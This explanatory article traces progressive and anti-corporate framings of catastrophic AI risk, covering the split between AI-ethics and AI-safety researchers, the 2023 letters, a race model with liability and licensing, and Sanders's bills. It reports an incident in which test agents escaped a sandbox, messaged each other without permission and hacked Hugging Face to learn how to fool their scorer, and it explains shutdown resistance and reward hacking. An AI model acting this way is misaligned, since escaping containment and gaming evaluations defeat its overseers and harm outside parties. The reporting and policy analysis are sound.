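# Progressive and anti-corporate framings of catastrophic AI risk

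## Two groups of AI critics and how they came to disagree

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. Some people on the political left present it as a problem of corporate power. They say companies race one another for profit, build systems they cannot reliably control, and answer to nobody. Others on the left, many of them researchers who study AI's current effects on people, reply that talk of extinction repeats the industry's advertising and hides harm already under way. Both groups distrust the large AI companies, but they disagree about whether warnings of human extinction help restrain those companies or benefit them. Most of the evidence on this disagreement comes from the United States.

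### Risks, harms and frames

Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as surveillance, biased decisions, worse working conditions, and harm to children and to communities near data centers. An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI, usually superintelligence, could end humanity. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both supporters and critics switch between "catastrophic," "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether the words differ. It also separates two routes to disaster. In the first, people cause it, by accident or on purpose, for example by using AI to design a pathogen. The second comes from the AI's own goals. The argument for it starts from the premise that nobody can specify exactly what they want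 from a powerful system, so its goal will differ somewhat from the intended one. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and gathers resources, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown or correction. If it can also improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, people will probably not regain control.

Neither route, told this way, has a company in it. Whether one appears depends on the frame, which is a choice of what to stress about an issue: its cause, its victims, who is to blame and what should be done. Take the plain sentence "Advanced AI could escape human control and kill millions of people." It might become any of these:

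- As a technical accident: "Engineers do not yet know how to make advanced AI do what they intend, and a system that slips out of their control could kill millions of people."
- As a matter of national security: "If a hostile government gets advanced AI before we do, it could lose control of it or turn it on us, and millions of people could die."
- As corporate power: "A few companies are racing for profit to build AI that they cannot control, nobody can hold them to account, and millions of people could die."

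Warnings about AI catastrophe can describe the same death toll but attribute it to different causes. The proposed remedy depends on the cause and may be more research, beating a rival or regulating an industry. In an anti-corporate frame, the cause is company power, profit and missing accountability. A linked message also ties extinction risk to labor, monopoly or present harms, for example by adding that the same companies sell software for monitoring warehouse workers.

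### Two fields with separate origins

AI-safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who focus on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then restated this worry as five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its score by means its designers never intended. Another was how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check.

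Much of the field's moral outlook came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good with limited money and time, and from longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied this community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close networks and shared jargon gave a fairly small group outsized influence on policy, with some risk that its members would all think alike.

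AI-ethics critics focus on present harms and on who holds power over AI. Their field grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape technology. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, introduced the field with a standard example, a system that refuses women the credit card limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose objective it was. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes attention to the communities that AI affects as the distinctive feature of the ethics side.

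Institutions on both sides date from the same few years. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on beneficial and safe AI, the Centre for Human-Compatible AI (2016), the Asilomar conference on AI principles (2017), and the AI Now Institute (2017), which is today a prominent critic of the industry. It attributes them all to one "AI community," which few people would do now. The two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, began in 2018.

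AI-ethics critics complain that funding and talent flow toward extinction risk, but some AI-safety advocates dispute that this imbalance exists, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). The Musk Foundation's gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, drew particular notice. The foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021 and was the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

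Bristow and colleagues find that a disagreement about probability underlies the complaints about money and manners. AI-safety advocates generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build an autonomous system that nobody can control. AI-ethics critics put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future, so they naturally suspect the motives of people who take the risk seriously, and much of the bitterness seems to follow from that suspicion. The two groups also weigh harm differently. Safety advocates count everybody, including people not yet born, while ethics critics give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

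The two groups were at odds before most of the public had heard of either. In November 2022, a couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience that the two communities "despise each other." He had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls the talk and notes that Aaronson had until recently thought the two communities' names were synonyms.

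### The two statements of 2023

The dispute became public in late March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter warned of risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us." It was also partly anti-corporate, which its critics tended to overlook. It called for outside audits and legal liability, and said that decisions about these risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

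The letter's first reference was "Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper that criticized large language models and compared them in its title to birds that talk without understanding. Its authors rejected the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have."

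On March 31, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) published a fuller reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with the letter that synthetic media should be watermarked and that unelected tech leaders should not decide how AI is developed. But they rejected its account of the danger, arguing that talk of "powerful digital minds" inflates what the products can do and shifts responsibility from companies to software. They named three harms that the letter had left out: worker exploitation and mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The letter's signatories had described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race." Gebru and colleagues answered that the race was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive," which regulation could change. Their reply already contained most of an anti-corporate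 framing of AI risk, but without the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The second statement came on May 30. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, but also Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

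The heads of three leading AI companies changed the argument by signing the May statement. In March, the signatories had asked companies to stop doing something, whereas the May statement was a sentence that contained no specific request. The press release called it crucial to deal with the harm people were already suffering from AI, but the sentence, which was the part that spread, did not mention that harm.

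Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would do damage comparable to that of a rogue AI much sooner, though they did not deny that a future system might wipe out humanity. They also argued that technology had historically been most dangerous in the hands of people using it to gather wealth and power, which the executives who had signed were well placed to do. They added that if the signatories truly thought current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments.

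The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published the same summer, brought the complaint to a wide scientific readership. Others used Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's exaggerated claims. On the safety side, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people could discuss extinction and present harms together.

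### How deep the division goes

Journalists began calling this a schism. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", called that description ahistorical in a July 2023 post, which OODA Loop republished. The two fields' origins support her, since they were never united. The hostility between them has lasted nonetheless. *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, takes up an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the ideas behind AI safety descend from the eugenics movement. AI-safety advocates call that charge unfair, and some outsiders agree that it lumps together largely unrelated ideas.

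Research papers nonetheless rarely attack the other field openly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other side. They found no real engagement in 95.4 percent of the papers. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, with ethics papers more prone to doing so, while 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two. A few misjudgments by the model would matter for categories that small, but they would barely change the finding that most papers don't engage with the other field.

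Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. But their keyword count showed that 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the researchers may be less divided than their public spokespeople.

### Who counts as a progressive audience

Bristow and colleagues warn that "two camps" is a caricature, and the same goes for "the left." At least five audiences go by that name, and evidence about one of them may not hold for the next:

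- Voters who lean left, whose views pollsters can measure and most of whom have never heard of the dispute between ethics and safety.
- Elected officials, such as Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.
- Unions, for whom AI is above all a question of jobs, pay and monitoring at work.
- Left magazines and podcasts, with the writers and academics around them.
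- AI-ethics researchers and groups, such as AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru works.

People on the left disagree about even the basics of AI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes several left publications claiming that chatbots merely predict the next word. A writer in The Nation compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows about two plus three. The essay portrays politicians more favorably. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, said that constituents who raised the subject with him were worried about what AI can do, not dismissive of it. The essay is a polemic with hand-picked quotations, so it cannot show how common either attitude is. But it gives reason to expect that a warning that moves Bores's constituents could fail to move the editors of The Nation, or could irritate them.

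### The Hugging Face incident

Politicians, magazine writers and people who test political messages now all refer to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure, and then into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. (Mitchell worked there when she signed the 2023 reply.) No human had directed the models to do this, and they were running with fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells.

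Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

Accounts differ on how many agents were involved. The most careful figures come from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without permission, 700 of which joined the attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* says that more than a thousand agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated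 scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised closer monitoring, stricter isolation and more work on alignment. This response fits the technical-accident frame almost exactly. Sanders cited the same attack when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and said humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs."

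## The argument that profit and competition cause catastrophic AI risk

People who blame profit and competition look for earlier causes than OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. They ask why a company builds systems it has trouble containing, and why it continues after some of them escape. They answer that the company gains from speed while people outside it bear most of the danger, that rivals will overtake it if it slows down, and that voters have no say.

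Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made this case at length in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. Lovely complained that socialists wrote about AI and discrimination, or AI and jobs, but stayed "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone. *Progressives Must Confront AI*, published in August 2026 by the progressive news site Common Dreams, calls the uncontrolled race to build AI "the most urgent threat humanity faces." It was written by a veteran of antiwar and anticolonial movements who used to think of AI as a secondary issue.

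In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick uses "extinction" to mean the end of "democratic possibility" in the United States. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits about AI, calls literal human extinction "esoteric" and compares it to a lightning strike. He shares the other two writers' account of the companies but uses it to explain a different disaster.

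### Who gains and who bears the danger

Lovely's evidence on the gains is mostly about Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in the year after ChatGPT came out. The larger gain would come from replacing human labor. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Jacobin's review of Lovely's later book *Obsolete*, repeats his observation that AI companies have been remarkably candid about wanting to do this.

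Some of the people who stand to gain from AI have also said they are afraid of it. A few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies." In a 2022 survey that Lovely cites, nearly half of machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

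When a factory owner keeps the profit and the neighbors breathe the smoke, economists call the harm to the neighbors an externality. Lovely applies the idea to AI companies, which he describes as "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear." He compares them to ExxonMobil, which knew by 1977 that its product warmed the climate, lied about it, and built its oil platforms higher. That is good evidence that a company can understand a danger and carry on, but it is weaker as a parallel to AI, because Exxon's scientists could measure the effect they were studying. Lovely concedes that scientists are still far from a consensus on permanent loss of control to machines.

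Extinction also differs from smoke because it would kill the factory owner, which gives executives a selfish reason for caution. But an executive who weighs only his own life against an enormous fortune will accept far more risk than someone who also counts eight billion other lives. Lovely spoke to people who thought some executives had other reasons to take the gamble. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, told him that techno-utopians in San Francisco would risk everyone's lives for a chance to live forever.

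Lovely uses autonomy to explain how people could lose control of a dangerous system that a company builds. A system that can act by itself for hours is worth more than one that waits for instructions, so he expects market pressure to push companies to hand over more and more decisions. He answers the common objection that people could simply unplug such a system by arguing that one powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. AI-safety advocates have long worried that a system would resist being shut down, but in Lovely's version it may not need to, because its owners will resist shutting it down.

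### What happens to a cautious company

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to be less cautious because rivals may get ahead. The best-documented case in Lovely's article is Google's reaction to Microsoft's AI-powered search engine in early 2023. Google declared a "code red," changed how much risk it would accept, and rushed out its chatbot Bard over the objections of staff, some of whom had called it "a pathological liar." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that with competition this intense, he didn't think "that intentions particularly matter."

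Google's release of Bard in 2023 shows that competition can lead a company to release a product early against internal advice. Bard embarrassed Google, but it was not very dangerous and did no great harm. Whether the same pressure makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how dangerous the rushed product is.

Companies have tried to protect themselves from this pressure. DeepMind's founders grew uneasy about what Google, which owned the company, would do with their inventions, and in 2017 they tried to break away. Google raised their pay, and they stayed. OpenAI gave its nonprofit board a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, and Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff. Within a week Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

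Later accounts found that OpenAI's directors fired Altman after slowly losing trust in him, and that no immediate safety worry drove the decision. Lovely's own reporting does not quite support the common account of the episode as safety losing to money. The episode does show that the board could not use its formal power over the company once investors and employees opposed the directors.

### A race between two invented firms

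A small example shows how firms can race toward an outcome that neither of them wants. All the numbers are invented. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they choose alike, they split the prize evenly. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent when both are careful, 6 percent when one is fast and 10 percent when both are. A catastrophe destroys the prize and also costs each firm a fixed loss. Each firm's payoff is therefore:

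share × (1 − chance of catastrophe) − loss × chance of catastrophe

With a loss of 100, for instance, two careful firms get 50 × 0.98 − 100 × 0.02 = 47 each.

| What the firms do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoffs if the loss is 100 | Payoffs if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 47 each | 29 each |
| One fast, one careful | 6% | 69.2 for the fast firm, 12.8 for the careful one | 15.2 for the fast firm, −41.2 for the careful one |
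| Both fast | 10% | 35 each | −55 each |

Suppose the loss is 100. If the rival is careful, a firm gets 69.2 by going fast and 47 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the firm gets 35 by going fast and 12.8 by being careful. Going fast yields more either way, so both firms do it and each gets 35, although each would have got 47 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A catastrophe is five times as likely when both firms go fast as when both are careful, and the table leaves out harm to anyone outside the two firms.

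If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for a firm, the firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, it can expect to gain 29 by being careful and 15.2 by going fast. Against a fast rival, it can expect to lose 41.2 by being careful and 55 by going fast. In both cases, going fast adds 26.2 to the firm's expected revenue and four percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Going fast is therefore the better choice only when the loss is below 655, the point at which 4 percent of the loss equals 26.2.

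A firm can be tempted by less than 80 percent of the market. With a loss of 100, anything above about 56 percent is enough. A firm that believes every chance in the table is really a tenth as large won't choose care until the loss passes roughly 7,400. Lovely relates this effect of beliefs to what safety researchers call the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each take a dangerous step alone, so the least worried person decides for everyone. He writes that, of everyone who has come to see AI as a threat to human survival, the people who founded today's AI companies were those with the most ambition and the least fear of risk.

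Real competition differs from the example in ways that could reduce the risk. Firms choose repeatedly, they can watch one another, and customers may prefer a more careful firm. The example also assumes that haste raises the danger fivefold, but nobody knows the real figure.

### From lawsuits to licenses

The obvious remedy is to increase the company's loss. If courts make a company pay for the damage it does, it will count harm to outsiders as part of its own loss, and it will choose to be careful once that loss exceeds 655. The Common Dreams article calls for developers to be legally responsible for preventable harm.

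But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a catastrophe does 10,000 worth of damage and the firm owns 300. A court can order it to pay 10,000, but it will pay 300 and go bankrupt. Its shareholders lose only their shares, because limited liability protects their other assets. So the firm plans around a loss of 300, and the threat of a lawsuit makes the race more expensive without stopping it. With that liability, two careful firms in the example would get 43 each, but each still does better by going fast, so both end up with 15.

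Legal scholars call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Compulsory insurance raises the amount available to what insurers can pay, which might cover a large cyberattack but not millions of deaths. After human extinction, there would be no court to sue in. Liability therefore works less well for the catastrophes this argument is about than for harms a company can pay for.

That is why people who start from liability tend to end up supporting licensing, which requires a decision before any harm occurs. A company that needs permission to train or release a system can lose its share of the prize by being careless, and that is a loss it can actually suffer, unlike the 10,000. An article in Common Dreams proposes licenses and independent safety evaluations for large new systems, along with inspections and disclosure of serious incidents. New data centers and chips for training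 the largest models would have to wait until their developers met enforceable standards, but construction for hospitals, universities and ordinary computing could continue. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar go further, with a bill to ban superintelligence.

A license that forces both hypothetical firms to be careful gives each 47 instead of 35. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that also binds its rivals, even if it refuses to slow down alone. A firm that expects to be the only fast one would not want the rule, because it would give up 69.2.

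Licensing is difficult because the regulator has to know what careful development looks like. The Common Dreams article puts the burden of proof on the company and says that development should pause wherever nobody can demonstrate safety. If AI-safety advocates are right that nobody can yet specify what they want from a very powerful system, no company could meet that test at present. The license requirement would then effectively ban the most advanced systems, a result the author would probably accept.

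### Whether voters have a say

Licensing works only if the government is willing to refuse licenses. The Nation, in an editorial introducing its 2026 special issue on AI, described an industry "already pouring hundreds of millions of dollars" into that year's elections. Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) contained the complaint that candidates were avoiding a popular issue because they feared attack ads from political committees funded by a few AI billionaires and corporations. Lovely reports that organizations spent roughly $94 million on AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023. By one estimate, all the AI-safety nonprofits and start-ups in the world received $144 million in all of 2022.

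Butterick worries about a slower and more fundamental loss of power. He argues that ordinary people have had two kinds of leverage over the powerful, their votes and their work, and that American workers needed both in the decades after the Gilded Age. If AI replaces most labor, they will have only their votes. They would also come to depend on the AI companies for what he calls "goodies," meaning cheap goods, health care and perhaps a basic income. The government would be short of money to provide these itself, since by his figures income taxes supplied 48 percent of federal revenue in 2023 and other payroll taxes another 36 percent. A private company could also cut off its critics, whereas the First Amendment protects people who criticize the government while receiving unemployment checks from it.

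Butterick compares the result to an oil state, where rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes have little reason to listen to them. Venezuela was a stable democracy for decades before its presidents used oil money to dismantle it. Norway is a counterexample, since it found oil in the 1960s and is still a thriving democracy. Butterick acknowledges this, but responds that Norway's success took fifty years of careful preparation and that the country still has high dropout and unemployment rates. Those problems are much milder than dictatorship, though. Norway's example suggests that a country with strong institutions can stay democratic when the money arrives, but whether the United States has such institutions is a matter of opinion.

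The claim that voters have no say is too strong, and the people who make this argument don't fully believe it. Lovely recounts that Microsoft helped lobby, unsuccessfully, to keep models like ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI law. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute reminded him that facial recognition had looked inevitable in 2018, before many places banned it. The Common Dreams article proposes a strategy that relies on public bodies' power to refuse the permits, land, water and grid connections that data centers need. These writers can fairly claim that the companies get to act first and that the public has to organize to catch up.

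### "Aligned with whom?"

AI researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does what people intend. The Common Dreams article asks, "aligned with whom?" A system might perfectly obey a dictator, a general, a spy agency or a profit-seeking company and still act against most of humanity. An engineer can completely solve the technical problem without addressing whose intentions the system follows.

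*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), gives the small-scale example of an AI assistant for doctors. It could free a doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The assistant works equally well in both cases, and the difference is who decides what it is for. Butterick's scenario of a lost democracy extends the same argument to a whole country, and he stresses that it could happen without malfunction or malice.

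Some on the left go further and say that a corporation is already a misaligned machine that pursues profit at the expense of everything it isn't paid to protect. Leftist friends have told Lovely that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. Lovely writes in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that the comparison is "not exactly reassuring," because a more capable agent with the same single-mindedness would produce more extreme results. Markus Anderljung, then policy chief at the think tank GovAI, told him that anyone worried about capitalism today should worry more about an economy that AI systems run for maximum profit.

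But "aligned with whom?" assumes that somebody can align the system. If nobody can, the company that built it loses control of it, and a better owner would too. The Common Dreams article makes this distinction, listing systems that escape their makers' intentions as one danger and obedient systems in bad hands as another.

A second Common Dreams essay from the same summer attributes the danger only to who controls AI. It argues that the catastrophe "requires no science fiction" because it is already happening "under the name of ownership," and it calls the nightmare of superintelligence "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up." This changes the subject from superintelligence to corporate ownership. A reader who accepts the argument could think the danger would end once the right people owned the machines, while an AI-safety advocate would think most of it still lay ahead.

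### Governments in the same race

The players in the two-firm table could also be two governments or two public laboratories, each afraid that the other will get there first. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built an enormous nuclear arsenal and a secret biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people nearby. Hendrycks has never confined the problem to business either. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he warned of a race between countries as well as corporations.

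Defenders of the corporate explanation can answer that a government has more to lose, because it has to care about public order and its citizens' lives, which a company can ignore. In the example, this would make the loss closer to 1,000 than to 100, and being careful would be the better choice. This answer is reasonable, but the choice depends on the loss relative to the prize, and being careful is better only when the loss is more than about six and a half times as large as the prize. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world sees a much bigger prize than a company does, and if the prize grows tenfold along with the loss, racing is again the better choice.

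Putting both laboratories under one owner does end the race. The owner would care about the combined payoff, which is 94 if both laboratories are careful, 82 if one goes fast and 70 if both do, so it would choose care. A private monopolist would make the same choice, which complicates the view that competition and monopoly are both to blame. This also affects whether antitrust or public ownership would make anyone safer.

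Countries have no common owner, so the remaining tool is a treaty. The Common Dreams article proposes common safety standards with China and eventually an agreement against uncontrollable superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Lovely that all AI hardware should sit in a few data centers under international supervision, with the same rules for every government and military. Both proposals require regulating states as well as companies, and neither depends on who owns the laboratories.

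Lovely also answered the objection that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. He relied on a 2023 estimate that Chinese language models were two to three years behind, and on the view that Chinese developers would slow down too because they copied so much published Western research. That reply is much weaker now. Schneier and Sanders cite China's success with frontier models that it releases for free, and conclude that pledges to scale back AI are futile. Their conclusion goes too far, since a treaty would bind both sides, but an American slowdown alone would gain less time than Lovely hoped.

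### What is left when the race stops

Even when both invented firms are careful, a 2 percent chance of catastrophe remains because of the technical problem, which a cautious public laboratory would also face. With these numbers, competition accounts for eight of the ten percentage points, so ending the race removes most of the danger. If the chance were 9 percent with care and 10 percent with haste, the firms would still race for the same reasons, but stopping them would reduce the danger only slightly. People who blame companies and people who blame the technology mostly disagree about how much of the risk comes from competition, which nobody has measured.

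The incidents of 2026 don't establish whether profit and competition cause catastrophic risk. The Common Dreams author changed priorities because of the Hugging Face attack, yet explains it in technical terms, writing that the systems pursued their goals "with methods their creators did not anticipate or control." Anthropic, Mistral and Meta have also reported models reaching outside systems. These companies are all in the same race, but they also use much the same technology, so either the race or the technology could be the common cause. A fair comparison would need a laboratory that builds equally powerful systems without commercial pressure, and there isn't one. Schneier and Sanders' example of public AI is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data with renewable hydropower. It shows that a model can be built without a profit motive, but it is much weaker than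 the leading companies' models, so its good behavior is little evidence of whether a public laboratory could control a superintelligence.

Schneier and Sanders divide AI's problems into technological ones, such as models mixing up facts or falling for tricks, and problems of capitalism, such as unfair energy costs and uncompensated publishers. The two are hard to separate in the case of flattery, which they count as technological even though they say companies leave it unsolved because users like it. The same could be true of more dangerous faults. Incentives influence which technical problems get money and attention, so the corporate explanation can partly explain dangers that look purely technical.

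The argument explains the risk of deliberate misuse less well. The Common Dreams author fears that AI will help a small group make a biological weapon, but a free model from a university could help them as much as one that a company sells. Competition may spread this capability sooner, but releasing models openly for the public good would also spread it.

People inside the companies also have motives other than profit. A developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders expect AI to make money obsolete and seek profit mainly to raise funds. AI pioneer Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession" by machines, and Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction as "speciesist." People with those views would want to build superintelligence under any economic system. But the developer added that investors then press for profit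 whatever the leaders' motives, and without investors such people would have had far less money to build with.

Lovely's article ends by calling the contest "capitalism versus humanity," but the heading over his main evidence makes a more limited claim, "Capitalism Makes It Worse." The Soviet Union and the remaining 2 percent don't refute this claim, because it doesn't say that companies are the whole cause. It also gives a reason to slow companies down even if the hardest problem is technical, since engineers rushing to meet a release date have less time to solve it.

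## How Sanders and other progressive politicians present the risk

Senator Bernie Sanders now makes an argument much like Lovely's, but he was focused on jobs when he called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025. "Frankly, I think you have got to slow this process down," he told CNN that month, in an interview quoted in Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders and AOC Want to Pump the Brakes on AI Development*. He asked how people would feed their families or pay the rent if there were no jobs. Nine months later he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and his announcement did not mention jobs.

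### Work and loneliness

In February 2026 Sanders spoke at Stanford University after meeting technology executives he declined to name. Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’* that Sanders spent most of his speech on work and on AI's effect on relationships. He told the students about a Washington restaurant with a Valentine's Day special for people and their "AI buddies." They laughed, and he replied that many people were coming to depend on AI for emotional support. He wanted the moratorium to "slow down the revolution and protect workers."

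Sanders also said that AI and robotics were "neither good nor bad," and that the question was whether a handful of billionaires or the general public would benefit. That question makes sense for jobs and wealth, because a government can tax the gains and share them, but it makes much less sense for extinction, because both groups would die.

### The March moratorium bill

On March 25, Sanders introduced a bill to impose the moratorium and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with findings, the facts Congress would state to justify it.

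Sanders built the findings almost entirely from other people's words. He began with ten warnings about unchecked AI, six of which concern jobs. The first is Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs." Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expects AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The list also includes Jeff Bezos, because Amazon reportedly plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots, and Larry Ellison, because he looks forward to a surveillance state in which constant recording keeps citizens well behaved. Extinction comes ninth, with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out." The last item is that Mark Zuckerberg is building a Manhattan-sized data center in Louisiana.

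Sanders lists personal fortunes alongside the predictions in these findings, but accuses nobody outright. Congress would formally find that Musk is worth $826.6 billion, and there are similar findings for Bezos, Ellison, Zuckerberg and Bill Gates.

Extinction is more prominent in the findings than its ninth place suggests. After the warnings, Sanders listed people who had called for regulation or a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity." Jobs come up in that list only in a line from the 2023 open letter. Musk calls AI "far more dangerous than nukes," and Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis say they would favor slowing down if others did too. The list ends with a statement by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that supports prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Sanders adopted this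 idea six months later as the basis for his September bill.

The remedy in March was mostly about jobs and local costs, though. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions:

- Federal officials would approve AI products before release, to make sure that they did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights "and the future of humanity."
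- Government policy would prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public would share in the companies' wealth.
- New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could refuse them.

The bill puts this linked message into legislation. Even if Congress passed a perfect safety law, the moratorium would continue until Congress had also dealt with jobs, electricity bills and union labor. The bill would reduce the risk of catastrophe mainly by limiting the growth of computing power. That might slow a company considerably, but the company could still train a dangerous model in the data centers it already had.

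Sanders also wanted to block exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), his office presented this as a way to stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet." Few countries would easily qualify, since their laws would have to cover jobs and electricity bills as well as safety.

### From the moratorium to the ban

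After introducing the bill, Sanders defended it in a Wall Street Journal essay, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. He asked six times how the country could "rush forward" and named a new danger each time. He attributed Congress's inaction to the more than $185 million the AI industry had spent to prevent regulation. In April he published *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI* (2026), a list of seven questions, in The Nation. On April 29 he held a panel with American and Chinese experts.

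Sanders's emphasis changed during the summer. On August 10 he wrote to Sam Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, asking them to pause AI development and "stop building machines that humans cannot control." According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he cited recent incidents in which models escaped their developers' control, and research in which scientists used AI to create new viruses. He reminded each company of its promise to stop if its systems became too risky, and warned that the Senate would act if the companies did not.

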